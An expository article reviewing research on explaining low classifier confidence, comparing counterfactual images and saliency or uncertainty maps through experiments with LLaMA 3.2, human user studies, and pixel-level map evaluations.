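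Unfamiliar objects need a different measurement. An experimenter can paste an astronaut into a clean lunar image, and then has both the clean version and the object's exact outline. The counterfactual should match the clean image inside the outline and change little outside it. The 20 km/h sign has no clean version even in principle, so a person has to compare the digits.

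## Testing whether the explanation helps people and language models

A counterfactual can correct the right defect and still be useless if the viewer can't tell what changed. To measure usefulness, experimenters have to compare results on a task with and without the explanation. For high-competency counterfactual images, the main experiment of this kind used a language model instead of people.

### Asking a language model for the cause

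Pohland and Tomlin used the 11-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2, a multimodal language model from 2024. They gave it a few sentences describing the classifier's training images and the competency estimator. Then they showed it a low-competency image and asked it to explain, in one sentence, which properties of the image might have lowered the classifier's confidence. In other runs, they showed it the original image and a counterfactual side by side and told it that the classifier was more confident about the image on the right.

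The counterfactuals came from Autoencoder Reconstruction (Reco), Latent Gradient Descent (LGD) and Latent Nearest Neighbors (LNN). Pohland and Tomlin graded every answer by hand against the planted cause. Each dataset has 100 images per cause, so the percentage for a single cause is also the number of images.

| Dataset | Shown with the original | Spatial anomaly | Brightness | Contrast | Saturation | Noise | Pixelation | Average |
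|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar | Nothing | 8% | 1% | 6% | 1% | 6% | 91% | 18.83% |
| | Reco | 28% | 10% | 13% | 7% | 73% | 77% | 34.67% |
| | LGD | 25% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 73% | 85% | 35.83% |
| | LNN | 21% | 7% | 12% | 14% | 82% | 87% | 37.17% |
| Signs | Nothing | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 98% | 19.00% |
| | Reco | 1% | 12% | 3% | 14% | 74% | 81% | 30.83% |
| | LGD | 0% | 21% | 1% | 12% | 64% | 81% | 29.83% |
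| | LNN | 0% | 12% | 1% | 11% | 70% | 81% | 29.17% |

Accuracy nearly doubles on the lunar images and rises by more than half on the signs, but from a very low level. A program that always answered "pixelation" would be right on 16.67% of the images, and LLaMA did only slightly better when given only the original image. Its sample answers suggest that pixelation was close to a default reply. For example, it described an overexposed 120 km/h sign as blurry and pixelated, and described a noisy image in much the same way.

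### Noise accounts for most of the gain

Noisy images accounted for 66% to 71% of the additional correct answers on the lunar dataset and 83% to 98% on the signs. Without them, the lunar average rose from 21.4% to between 27.0% and 28.4%, and the sign average rose only from 20.8% to between 21.0% and 23.0%.

LLaMA's accuracy on pixelation fell when it was given a counterfactual, which offset some of the improvement on the other four causes. Its accuracy on those four together rose from 4.0% to about 14% on the lunar images and from 1.5% to between 6.0% and 8.5% on the signs. LLaMA still got at least 85% of these harder cases wrong.

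Pohland and Tomlin suggest that noise and pixelation are easy to see and well known to harm classifiers, while people discuss brightness, contrast and saturation less often as causes of low confidence. The second image may also have helped LLaMA tell noise from pixelation, since a clean picture shows that the speckle isn't part of the scene. If LLaMA then started calling some pixelated images noisy, that would explain why its accuracy on pixelation fell. A breakdown of the wrong answers would show whether this happened, but the results include only the share of correct answers.

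LLaMA's results were most disappointing on the 20 km/h signs. The prompt listed the seven speed limits that the classifier can recognize, so LLaMA only had to read the sign and check it against the list to find that 20 was missing. It did this twice in 100 attempts without a counterfactual, and at most once when given a counterfactual.

Grading by hand also leaves some room for judgement. LLaMA often wrote several sentences instead of one, and its answer about the overexposed sign listed low resolution, noise and distortion as possible problems. Pohland and Tomlin don't say how the graders scored answers that listed several defects, or whether they knew which images LLaMA had seen. The jump in accuracy on noisy images is too large for lenient grading to explain, but the small changes on contrast could depend on how strictly the answers were graded.

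The experiment also lacks an important control, in which LLaMA receives the original and an arbitrary high-competency image. Any clean picture of the simulated moon would show what the surface normally looks like, and the LNN results suggest that this could matter. LNN only looks up a similar calibration image and decodes it, but it did about as well as LGD. The differences between the three methods are small enough to be chance. So the experiment shows that a second, cleaner image helps LLaMA, but not that the image has to be a counterfactual.

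### Invented objects and inverted reasons

Some of LLaMA's wrong answers sounded convincing. For one oversaturated lunar image, its answer attributed the lower confidence to a small blue object in the top left corner, but the image contained no such object. The answer added that the second image contained nothing similar and gave this as a reason for the higher confidence.

The prompt may encourage answers like this, because the model is told that two images differ in a way that matters and is asked to name the difference. A model that doesn't detect the change in colour still has to answer, and a strange object is a plausible reason for a classifier to be unsure. Allowing the reply "I can't see a relevant difference" would probably reduce the number of invented answers.

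In another case, LLaMA identified the right property but reversed its direction. Pohland and Tomlin had raised the contrast of a sign until the classifier was no longer confident, and the counterfactual lowered the contrast again. LLaMA's answer described the original as having too little contrast and the counterfactual as having more. Low contrast is the more familiar problem, so the model may have relied on what usually makes pictures hard to read. An operator following this answer would raise the contrast further and make the image worse.

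The simple brightness and contrast measurements suggested for planted causes can catch most inversions. A system could measure both images first, put the numbers in the prompt, and then reject any explanation that contradicts them.

### Fine-tuning makes the counterfactual unnecessary

Pohland and Tomlin also trained LLaMA on the task. For each dataset, they collected 3,000 new low-competency images, 500 per cause, and automatically labeled each with a short explanation, such as "The original image is over-saturated." They then fine-tuned the model for ten passes through these examples using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network.

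Accuracy rose to between 99.5% and 100% on the signs and to roughly 96% to 98% on the lunar images. (The average listed for LNN on the lunar images is 95.83%, but the six values it summarizes average 96.67%.) The counterfactual no longer helped. On the lunar images, the model was right 98.17% of the time with the original alone and slightly less often with any of the counterfactuals. Most of that difference came from brightness, where accuracy fell from 90% to between 81% and 84%. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that the second image can distract a model that can already identify the relevant features.

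The near-perfect scores make sense because fine-tuning changes the task. The pre-trained model has to generate a possible cause, while the fine-tuned one only has to choose among six causes, each with 500 training examples. The training and test images contain the same kinds of alteration, most of which are visible without a comparison. An ordinary image classifier with six outputs could probably do the same job.

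This works only if the developers know the possible causes in advance. If a raindrop on the lens blurs half a sign, the fine-tuned model will probably give one of its six familiar explanations. Counterfactuals are most useful for causes that nobody has listed, and the experiment doesn't include any such causes.

### Stronger readers may benefit less

Multimodal models in late 2026 are much better at reading images than LLaMA 3.2, so the accuracies in the table are a poor guide to what a system built today would achieve. The gain from a counterfactual could also be larger or smaller. A better model might detect a change in saturation that LLaMA missed, but it might also identify the problem from the original image alone.

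Research on text shows that an explanation can help a weak reader and harm a strong one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of its own behaviour helps another model predict what the first model would do if the input changed. The readers were five models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained versions of two Qwen models gave no benefit. After training, the explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong readers predict better without help, so a misleading explanation can reduce their accuracy more. Counterfactual images could have the same effect if a decoder removes harmless details along with the real defect.

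### Can people predict when a model will be unsure?

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on people by asking them to predict a model's uncertainty. Each question showed a case the model was uncertain about and a similar case it was certain about, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third case. The cases came from two tabular datasets, one on law students' grades and one on whether defendants reoffend.

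In one question, the model was uncertain about a young man who had a previous conviction and had reoffended before. It was certain about another young man who had no previous conviction and had not reoffended. Participants had to predict the model's response to a third young man, who had also done neither. The two examples also differed in race, so participants had to guess which differences mattered.

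Four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions each. Everyone saw the same uncertain cases, and the groups differed only in the source of the certain case: CLUE, a person who had matched it to the uncertain case, a random draw, or the single-step sensitivity method.

| Source of the certain case | All questions | Model certain about the third case | Model uncertain about the third case |
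|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22% | 71.00% | 96.25% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.22% | 38.00% | 92.50% |
| Random | 61.67% | 31.00% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 52.78% | 20.90% | 92.50% |

CLUE's advantage comes almost entirely from the cases in which the model was certain. In the other groups, participants tended to answer "uncertain" regardless of the question. The design encouraged this by pairing each uncertain example with a similar-looking third case. CLUE's examples made people less likely to assume that the model would be uncertain about the third case too. This is useful because it shows people where the model stops being uncertain.

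The comparison with human-chosen examples favors CLUE, because the person doing the matching had to pick from a pool of real cases, while CLUE could construct one that differed in just the right respects. The very small reported p-values also overstate the evidence, because the test treats all answers as independent even though each person gave 18 and everyone in a group saw the same questions. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may be dependent. Still, the CLUE group's lead of 20 percentage points over the next best group is large.

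Their small study with handwritten digits is closer to the problem of explaining why a model is unsure about an image. They used only fours, sevens and nines, and removed 520 sevens with a dash through the stem from the training set, along with fours that have a closed, triangular top. The experimenters therefore knew why the model was uncertain about both kinds of digit.

Five graduate students saw example digits labeled by whether the model was certain, then predicted its uncertainty on ten new digits. They were right 67% of the time. Five others also saw CLUE's corrected version of each uncertain example, and they were right 88% of the time, or about ten more correct answers out of 50. The second group also saw more pictures, and the study, like the LLaMA experiment, did not control for this.

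A larger study supports the idea that people can use explanations of confidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, recruited 180 people online and used tabular data on income and on employees leaving a company. Their search looks for a nearby case $x'$ whose confidence $U(x')$ is on the other side of a threshold $T$. To raise confidence, it solves

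$$\min_{x'} \; \|x - x'\|_{1,w} + |U(x') - T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(x') > T$$

with the added condition that the predicted class stays the same. (The weights $w$ put the variables on comparable scales.) The search can also run in the other direction. For example, the model predicted with 57.8% confidence that a man with a service job earned less than $50,000. Had he been a manager, the prediction would have been the same, but with only 30.1% confidence.

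Participants had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. Those who saw counterfactuals, either in a table or as a graph, did significantly better than those who saw no explanation, and they trusted the model more. However, the control group had no information about confidence, while the explanations sometimes listed the same values that appeared in the question. In those cases, a participant could look up the answer without understanding much about the model.

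People reversed trends, just as LLaMA did. Among people who saw tables in the income task, 23 of the 24 errors about numerical variables were reversals. In the other task, people often assumed that confidence changed steadily with job level, although it was highest at level 2. Others refused to apply what they had learned from a sales representative to a lab technician. A single counterfactual image can lead to similar errors, because one pair of pictures doesn't show whether confidence keeps rising or falls again as a sign gets darker.

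### Comparing counterfactuals with a plain set of images

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) included the kind of control that the LLaMA experiment lacks. The researchers built a dataset of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. The true difference between the animals is the position of their legs, but the researchers also linked colour and block shape to the class, so a classifier could learn these as shortcuts. They then changed one property at a time to measure which properties the classifier used.

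Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. One group saw counterfactuals that gradually changed an animal from one class to the other. Another group saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by how strongly the classifier favoured each class. The experimenters registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 62 participants remained in the first group and 71 in the second.

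| Property | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Average | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference in the average wasn't statistically significant, but the average combines two opposite effects. Counterfactuals made it easier to find the colour shortcut, but they also misled people about the background, which the classifier ignored. The generator had changed the background only about a fifteenth as much as the leg position, yet 21 participants noticed the change and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

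An autoencoder that redraws a whole road sign makes much larger unintended changes. This experiment is therefore a good reason to measure how much unrelated properties change before showing counterfactuals to anyone. It also suggests an easier way to explain low competency, which is to show the doubtful image beside a grid of familiar images sorted by competency score.

A bad explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Participants who saw maps of generally eye-catching regions, which had nothing to do with the classifier, predicted its decisions less well than those who saw no explanation. In CLUE's study, participants similarly did worse with examples from the sensitivity method than with random cases.

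### Teaching people to recognise birds

Counterfactuals can also help people learn a task that a classifier already does well. Goyal and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar bird species. In each session, a participant practised on nine pictures of two species, with an example of each for reference, and then identified five more from memory. After a wrong answer during practice, one group learned only that the answer was wrong. Another also saw a heat map of the region that mattered most for the predicted species. A third saw matching regions in two birds, such as the beaks, that would change the classifier's answer if swapped.

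The 26 graduate students in machine learning averaged 71.09% test accuracy without an explanation, 74.29% with the heat map and 78.77% with the counterfactual. The evidence for a real difference is weak, because the counterfactual's advantage had a confidence level of 87% over no explanation and only 51% over the heat map, both below the usual 95%. In a follow-up with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with counterfactuals. This is encouraging, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

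Later work uses generated images for similar purposes. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) altered training pictures to make the features of the correct category stand out more, and also used a model to select which pictures to show. People trained this way categorised new pictures more accurately and spent 20% to 23% less time in training. The tasks included categorising skin lesions and tissue samples, which novices find difficult. The altered pictures resemble high-competency counterfactuals whose class must stay correct. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) generates counterfactuals that show the smallest visible differences between categories while keeping the individual recognisable.

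People can succeed at these tasks without understanding the classifier. A participant can learn to tell two birds apart and still not know when the classifier will fail. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of a different kind of visual explanation for bird classifiers, therefore scores separately whether participants picked the true species and whether they picked the species the model predicted. The two scores differ when the model is wrong, so the second is the better measure for someone deciding whether to trust the model.

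### How people would explain the mistake themselves

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, reversed the usual experiment and asked people to make the counterfactuals. They took 50 handwritten digits that a network had misread and told 42 computer science students the wrong label and the right one. The students then edited each digit with a digital pen and eraser to help the network label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes. Another five students did the same for 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

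Delaney and colleagues compared these 2,250 drawings with the output of four algorithms. Min-Edit changes the image as little as possible, and CEM-PN and VLK add an autoencoder to keep the result realistic. Revise searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, much like LGD but with a target class.

People changed the digits far more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did. They made smaller edits when told to make minimal changes, but these were still larger than the algorithms' edits. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while the algorithms either made almost invisible changes to a few pixels or failed. People also added strokes more often than they erased them.

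With random parts of the network switched off, its average confidence was also higher for the human-made digits (0.94) than for the algorithms' versions (0.33 to 0.66). Revise had the lowest figure, although its changes were about as large as people's by one of the two distance measures, so a large change doesn't guarantee a clear result. Human edits were also closer to typical examples of the correct class by several other measures, though Revise did better on some of them.

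The comparison used the average of all the drawings for each image. Averaging tends to understate how much people change, because a stroke that only half of them add appears at half strength, so the finding that people make larger edits is solid. But averaging also reduces the effect of individual habits, which may make the human versions look more typical than a single person's drawing would.

For low competency, these results favour decoded images over nearly invisible pixel changes. A high-competency search also continues past the boundary between two classes until the classifier is confident, so its results should look more like what people draw. But the experiment doesn't test whether the images people produce help them understand the network. Someone who turns a bad 5 into a neat 5 is using their knowledge of digits and knows nothing about the network. If the network is unsure because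 of a faint smudge in the corner, a neat 5 with the smudge still there doesn't explain the uncertainty.

Only about 7% of counterfactual methods had been tested with users on their specific claims, according to a survey that Delaney and colleagues cite. The results are mixed. In one study with 1,150 participants, examples from the same class helped people understand a doodle classifier, but contrasting examples from other classes didn't. In another study, on insulin advice, people followed the system's incorrect recommendations as well as its correct ones.

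Many newer studies measure something other than how well people understand the model. For example, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) uses one of its two user studies to evaluate the quality of the edits and whether each changes only one feature. Good edits are necessary, but people can think an edit is good and still misjudge the model.

### Designing a better test

A good study of low-competency images would give people the same job as LLaMA, which Pohland and Tomlin themselves recommend. It should use images with planted causes and vary what participants see next to the doubtful image:

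| Shown next to the doubtful image | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Measures what people can see without help |
| An arbitrary high-competency image | Shows whether any normal image would do |
| The most similar real photograph | Shows whether a lookup is enough |
| A nearly identical image from Image Gradient Descent | Acts as a placebo, with the same wording but no visible correction |
| The counterfactual under test | Measures the benefit of the method |
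| The clean image before the alteration | Shows the best result a counterfactual could achieve |

The last condition, which shows the clean image as a perfect correction, tests whether failures come from the generated images or from the readers. If people can't name high saturation even with the clean image, a better generator won't help. If they can name it with the clean image but not with the counterfactual, the problem is the generator. The 20 km/h signs have no clean image, so they need a separate analysis.

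Participants should do more than name the cause:

1. Describe the problem in their own words, then choose from a list that includes "something else" and "can't tell". The list should distinguish too much contrast from too little, to catch inverted answers.
2. Predict whether the classifier will be confident, and whether it will be right, on new images without an explanation.
3. Decide what to do with the original image: accept the label, correct the image or ask for another photograph.
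4. Say how sure they are of each answer.

The third task can show whether counterfactuals mislead people. Some should show a clean 30 km/h sign where the original says 20, so that the experimenters can count how many people mistakenly think the original says 30. The ratings in the fourth task show whether people are less confident when they answer incorrectly. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, average confidence with one method was 2.95 on a four-option scale for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. A counterfactual is harmful if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

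A final round without help would show whether people have learned something lasting. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) uses this design, with one task before the assistance and another after it. Experimenters can also have each participant answer first without the explanation and then with it, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does with language models. People may improve their answers just by looking a second time, so the control groups need a second look too.

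Studies should test interactive tools as a separate condition. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) explores explanations of bird classifiers that let the user pick a different attribute and see the edited image and the new explanation. For a sign the model is unsure about, a brightness slider with a live competency score would let people test their guess about the glare directly.

The study also needs enough participants. To detect a rise in accuracy from $p_1 = 0.5$ to $p_2 = 0.6$ with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

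$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \big[ p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) \big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 385$$

independent answers. Answers from the same person aren't independent. If each person judges 12 images and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of $1 + 11 \times 0.1 = 2.1$. That means about 68 people per group, compared with ten in CLUE's main study and five in its study of digits.

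The same test with current language models would be much cheaper, and experimenters could run every condition on all 1,200 of Pohland and Tomlin's images. They should swap the left and right images in half of the runs, hide the condition from the graders and record the cause given in each wrong answer. They should also test a simple program that compares each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and noise with normal values. It might well beat LLaMA's 37% without any counterfactual, and if it also beat the newer models, there would be little reason to use them to identify these defects.

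## Choosing between counterfactual images and saliency maps

A saliency map can explain why a classifier is unsure by colouring the original image, whereas a counterfactual is a second image in which the scene has changed. If an astronaut in a lunar scene makes the classifier unsure, a good map marks the astronaut, but someone looking at the counterfactual has to notice that the astronaut is gone.

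### Maps that explain a prediction

Most saliency maps explain a label, not doubt. One of the most widely used methods, Grad-CAM, looks at the feature maps $F_k$ in a late convolutional layer, which record where in the image each learned pattern appears. It weights each one by its average influence on the raw score $a_c$ of a class and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k F_k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial F_k(i,j)}$$

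Here $n$ is the number of positions in a feature map. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that support class $c$. If the classifier labels the lunar scene "smooth ground", the map should mark the ground. Because the astronaut supports no terrain class, the map can leave the astronaut unmarked even when the astronaut is the reason not to trust the label.

Maps of predictions also seem to be least dependable when the model is unsure. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) sorted cases from three tabular datasets into equal groups by model uncertainty and added noise to the inputs. In all three datasets, the explanations for the most uncertain group changed most. Removing the features that an explanation ranked highest also shifted the prediction less for uncertain cases, which Mikriukov and colleagues take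 as a sign that those explanations are less faithful. I find this second result less convincing because they measured the shift in log-odds, and a confident prediction starts with higher log-odds, so it can drop more.

Their test on images used 100 photographs of tomato leaves. As they added more noise, the network's average uncertainty rose and the maps for the clean and noisy photographs became less alike. The rank correlation between uncertainty and map similarity was −1.0, but it comes from only seven noise levels, and the noise could have caused both trends. The study also covers only maps of predictions, so it doesn't show whether maps of uncertainty are more stable.

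### Five ways to map low competency

Pohland and Tomlin built five kinds of map for low competency in their 2024 study of image regions. Four of them first divide the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, using a fast standard algorithm that needs no training. Every method then gives each region a number for how much it contributes to the low competency:

- **Cropping** divides the image into a grid, cuts out the area around each cell and computes the competency score of the cut-out. A low score counts against that cell.
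- **Masking** hides everything except one segment and scores what is left. A low score counts against the visible segment.
- **Perturbation** hides only one segment. If the score of the whole image rises, the hidden segment was part of the problem.
- **Competency gradients** measure how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and average the result over each segment.
- **Reconstruction loss** paints one segment white and has an autoencoder fill it in, using the features that the classifier extracts. A large error means that the segment is unfamiliar.

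Cropping and masking produce images that look nothing like the training images, so a patch of sky on a blank background may get a low score even though the sky itself is familiar. This may be why masking often reversed the expected order on the lunar images and assigned the least blame to unfamiliar objects.

Perturbation is the saliency method most similar to a counterfactual image, because it changes the image and measures the effect on the score. But blurring or blanking out an astronaut leaves a hole that can be as strange as the astronaut. Gradient methods leave no hole, but they measure the effect of changes too small to remove an astronaut.

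Reconstruction doesn't use the competency score, so it would produce the same map even if the image had a high score. The map shows what is unfamiliar in the image, which isn't necessarily what lowered the score. Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge this difference and suggest combining reconstruction with gradients, which depend directly on the score.

### How well the maps find unfamiliar pixels

To test the maps, the researchers labelled by hand every region showing content missing from the training images: astronauts and structures on the moon, the digit 2 on the 20 km/h signs, and the area around the pavilion in the park. In the table, "found" is the share of these unfamiliar pixels that a map flagged, and "precision" is the share of flagged pixels that were unfamiliar.

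| Map | Lunar, found | Lunar, precision | Signs, found | Signs, precision | Park, found | Park, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 70.01% | 26.48% | 54.37% | 2.30% | 48.48% | 53.51% |
| Masking | 33.07% | 65.06% | 20.32% | 4.55% | 29.00% | 44.73% |
| Perturbation | 29.74% | 59.22% | 32.24% | 12.77% | 22.47% | 27.76% |
| Gradients | 51.32% | 64.44% | 60.99% | 12.76% | 81.13% | 81.99% |
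| Reconstruction | 88.87% | 93.53% | 58.14% | 26.20% | 79.35% | 84.53% |
| Grad-CAM | 32.50% | 25.32% | 36.78% | 4.53% | 33.22% | 72.27% |

Reconstruction is excellent on the lunar images and about as good as gradients on the park images. On the park images, averaging the reconstruction and gradient maps raised the share of unfamiliar pixels found to 90.26%, at a precision of 81.22%. Averaging also increased false alarms, leaving only 62.33% of the familiar pixels unflagged.

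The study also reports overall accuracy, the share of all pixels that a map classifies correctly. Masking scores 84.01% on the lunar images, which sounds good for a map that misses two thirds of the unfamiliar pixels. If $p$ is the share of pixels that are unfamiliar, $t$ the share of those that the map finds and $n$ the share of familiar pixels that it leaves alone, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,t + (1-p)\,n$$

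For masking, $t$ is 0.3307 and $n$ is 0.9299, so $p$ must be about 0.15, though this is approximate because the published rates are averages over images. A blank map would therefore be about 85% accurate, which is more accurate than masking. On the signs, the digit 2 covers about 3.5% of the picture, so a blank map would score about 96.5%, compared with 92.19% for reconstruction.

The size of the target also affects precision. On the signs, reconstruction's precision of 26.20% is more than seven times what random flagging would achieve, but its map still flags nearly three wrong pixels for every right one. In the park, about two thirds of the pixels are unfamiliar, so random flagging would be right about two thirds of the time, and Grad-CAM's 72.27% is only slightly better.

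Pohland and Tomlin conclude that Grad-CAM and nine related methods aren't suited to mapping competency. The lunar results support this. For example, SmoothGrad had an accuracy of 77.51% but found only 18.19% of the unfamiliar pixels. The sign results are less clear. LayerCAM, one of the prediction maps, found 54.00% of the pixels in the digit 2 at a precision of 14.09%, about as good as competency gradients. Eigen-CAM, another prediction map, found 62.17%, more than any of the five competency maps, but its precision was only 6.78%.

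I don't think these two maps detected anything unfamiliar. A classifier needs the first digit to classify any speed limit sign, so a map of its prediction would probably mark the 3 on an ordinary 30 km/h sign too. Adding familiar signs to the test would settle this, because a map of low competency should be mostly blank for those signs.

The better competency maps also make errors. Gradients missed dark objects that blended into the lunar shadows, and on the signs they often gave more weight to the 0 than to the 2. In the park, both gradients and reconstruction tended to miss unfamiliar gravel, which resembles the dirt and short grass in the training images. The segmentation also produced strange regions on the signs and in the park, so a better segmentation algorithm alone might improve the maps.

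### Turning a counterfactual into a heat map

A counterfactual can also be shown as a map by subtracting the original image from it. Antorán and colleagues display CLUE's results this way, giving each squared change a positive sign where the pixel became brighter and a negative sign where it became darker. On a handwritten digit, the map can show one stroke to add and another to erase, which an ordinary heat map can't do.

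The map also includes every unintended change the decoder makes. Suppose a counterfactual darkens a pixel in the glare from 0.9 to 0.5 and a pixel in a sticker by the same amount. Both get the value −0.16, even if the sticker had no effect on the classifier's uncertainty. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) criticise CLUE for this in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, arguing that a plain comparison of pixel values is a poor measure of how much each pixel contributes.

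Their alternative adds up the effect of each pixel along a path from a confident counterfactual to the original image. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the counterfactual to 1 at the original, and $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, pixel $i$ receives

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

At each small step, the method multiplies the change in the pixel by the effect of that pixel on the entropy at that point. The shares of all the pixels add up to the difference in entropy between the two images:

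$$\sum_i A_i = H(\text{original}) - H(\text{counterfactual})$$

The counterfactual has almost no entropy, so the shares account for nearly all the uncertainty about the original. If the entropy in the example falls by 0.6 and only the pixel in the glare affects it, that pixel's share is 0.6 and the sticker's is 0.

An older method, integrated gradients, computes the same sum along a straight line from a black image to the photograph. For one photograph of a pet, it marked a leash and a human hand, which plausibly explain the model's uncertainty. But a pixel that is black in the photograph doesn't change along that line, so its share is always zero. The images along the line also don't resemble the training images, which makes the map noisy.

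To avoid both problems, Perez and colleagues build the path as follows:

1. Search the latent space of a variational autoencoder for an image that resembles the original, belongs to the class the classifier predicted and has almost no entropy.
2. Run a second search for the point that decodes to the best copy of the original.
3. Move in a straight line between the two points and decode each step, so that the images along the path stay realistic.
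4. Add a short straight path in pixel space from the copy to the original, to account for errors in the copy.
5. Add up each pixel's contribution along the whole path.

The requirement in step 1 affects what the map explains. If the classifier leans towards 9 for a badly written 4, the map shows what keeps the image from being a clear 9. A CLUE search could end at a 4 instead.

It is useful for a map's shares to add up to the total entropy, but this doesn't make the map correct, because dividing the entropy equally among all the pixels would give the same total. The map still needs a test of whether its highest-ranked pixels matter.

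### Attributing uncertainty without a generator

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) use gradients instead of counterfactuals in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. They object that CLUE must solve an optimisation problem for every image, and that generative models are hard to train and unreliable for complex images. In their examples, CLUE's maps also tended to mark several areas along an object's boundary rather than one clear region.

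UA-Backprop starts from the entropy formula, which is a sum with one term per class. It passes each class's share back to the raw class scores of five separately trained networks, then distributes the shares among the pixels that influence each score. The pixels' shares add up to the total uncertainty and are never negative, so the map can show where a problem is but not whether to add or remove something there.

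Both papers compare their maps with CLUE's by blurring the pixels that each map ranks highest and recording the largest share of the uncertainty that this removes. The figures below are for blurring up to 5% of the image, or 10% for the faces. The papers measure the percentage blurred and the uncertainty differently, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Images | Study's own method | Own method | CLUE |
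|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Path from a counterfactual | 87% | 29% |
| Faces, smiling or not | Path from a counterfactual | 39% | 3% |
| Handwritten digits | UA-Backprop | 85% | 87% |
| House numbers | UA-Backprop | 76% | 35% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | UA-Backprop | 30% | 15% |

CLUE's maps do badly on faces and photographs, where its generator works worst. On digits, CLUE removes 29% of the uncertainty in one study and 87% in the other. Wang and colleagues measured only model uncertainty and chose the amount of blur for each image, while Perez and colleagues measured total entropy and set the blur once for each task. I wouldn't draw a conclusion about digits from a test that depends so much on its settings.

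Much of the gain from the path method comes from its starting image, the counterfactual. On digits, a straight line from the counterfactual to the original also removed 87% of the uncertainty. The realistic path helped on faces, where it removed 39% of the uncertainty about smiles, compared with 22% for the straight line.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate a region known to raise uncertainty. They replaced a 10-by-10-pixel patch of an image with the same area of a training image and kept the 200 cases in which this raised the uncertainty most. Then they drew a box of the same size around the brightest part of each map. On average across three datasets, the box overlapped the replaced patch well enough to count as correct in 26% of cases for UA-Backprop and 14% for CLUE, so neither map is reliable enough to trust on a single photograph. (The published average for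 CLUE is 11.4%, but its three values average 14.4%.)

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A map that shows which parts of an image make a model unsure may not show why. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) produce separate maps for missing evidence (vacuity) and conflicting evidence (dissonance). PaRCE's two factors make a similar distinction.

The method needs a specially trained classifier whose outputs are amounts of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. These give a belief $b_k$ in each class and a vacuity $u$:

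$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$$

With ten classes and no evidence, the vacuity is 1. If two classes have 45 units of evidence each, the vacuity falls to 0.1, but the classifier assigns equal belief to both. The first case calls for more training data or a warning, and the second for a closer look at what separates the two classes.

To place the vacuity in the image, Jeong and colleagues make a prediction map $A_k$ for each class, scale it to run from 0 to 1 and compute

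$$u(i,j) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\, A_k(i,j)$$

at each position. This formula has an awkward consequence. A patch of empty background that supports no class gets the maximum value of 1, in a confident image as well as a doubtful one. An astronaut that supports no class gets the same value, so the map can't distinguish the astronaut from the background.

The dissonance map seems more useful. It marks places where the prediction maps of two or more believed classes overlap. For a photograph of a cat, the classifier's belief was 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", and the map marked the face and upper body. A viewer learns that these parts could belong to either animal.

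Deletion tests support the maps only modestly on colour pictures, and the dissonance test on handwritten digits had just five usable images. Jeong and colleagues point out that the beliefs come from the whole image. The method spreads them over the picture without checking how the classifier would classify a dog's face or body alone. Running the classifier separately on each of 50 segments of the picture would check this, but would take about 50 times as much computation.

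### What each format can show

The cause of the model's low confidence matters more to the choice than any average score. When the cause is an unfamiliar object, a saliency map is usually the better explanation because it marks the object and leaves the rest of the scene intact. The decoder that produces a counterfactual image may also smooth out rocks or move shadows that had nothing to do with the low confidence.

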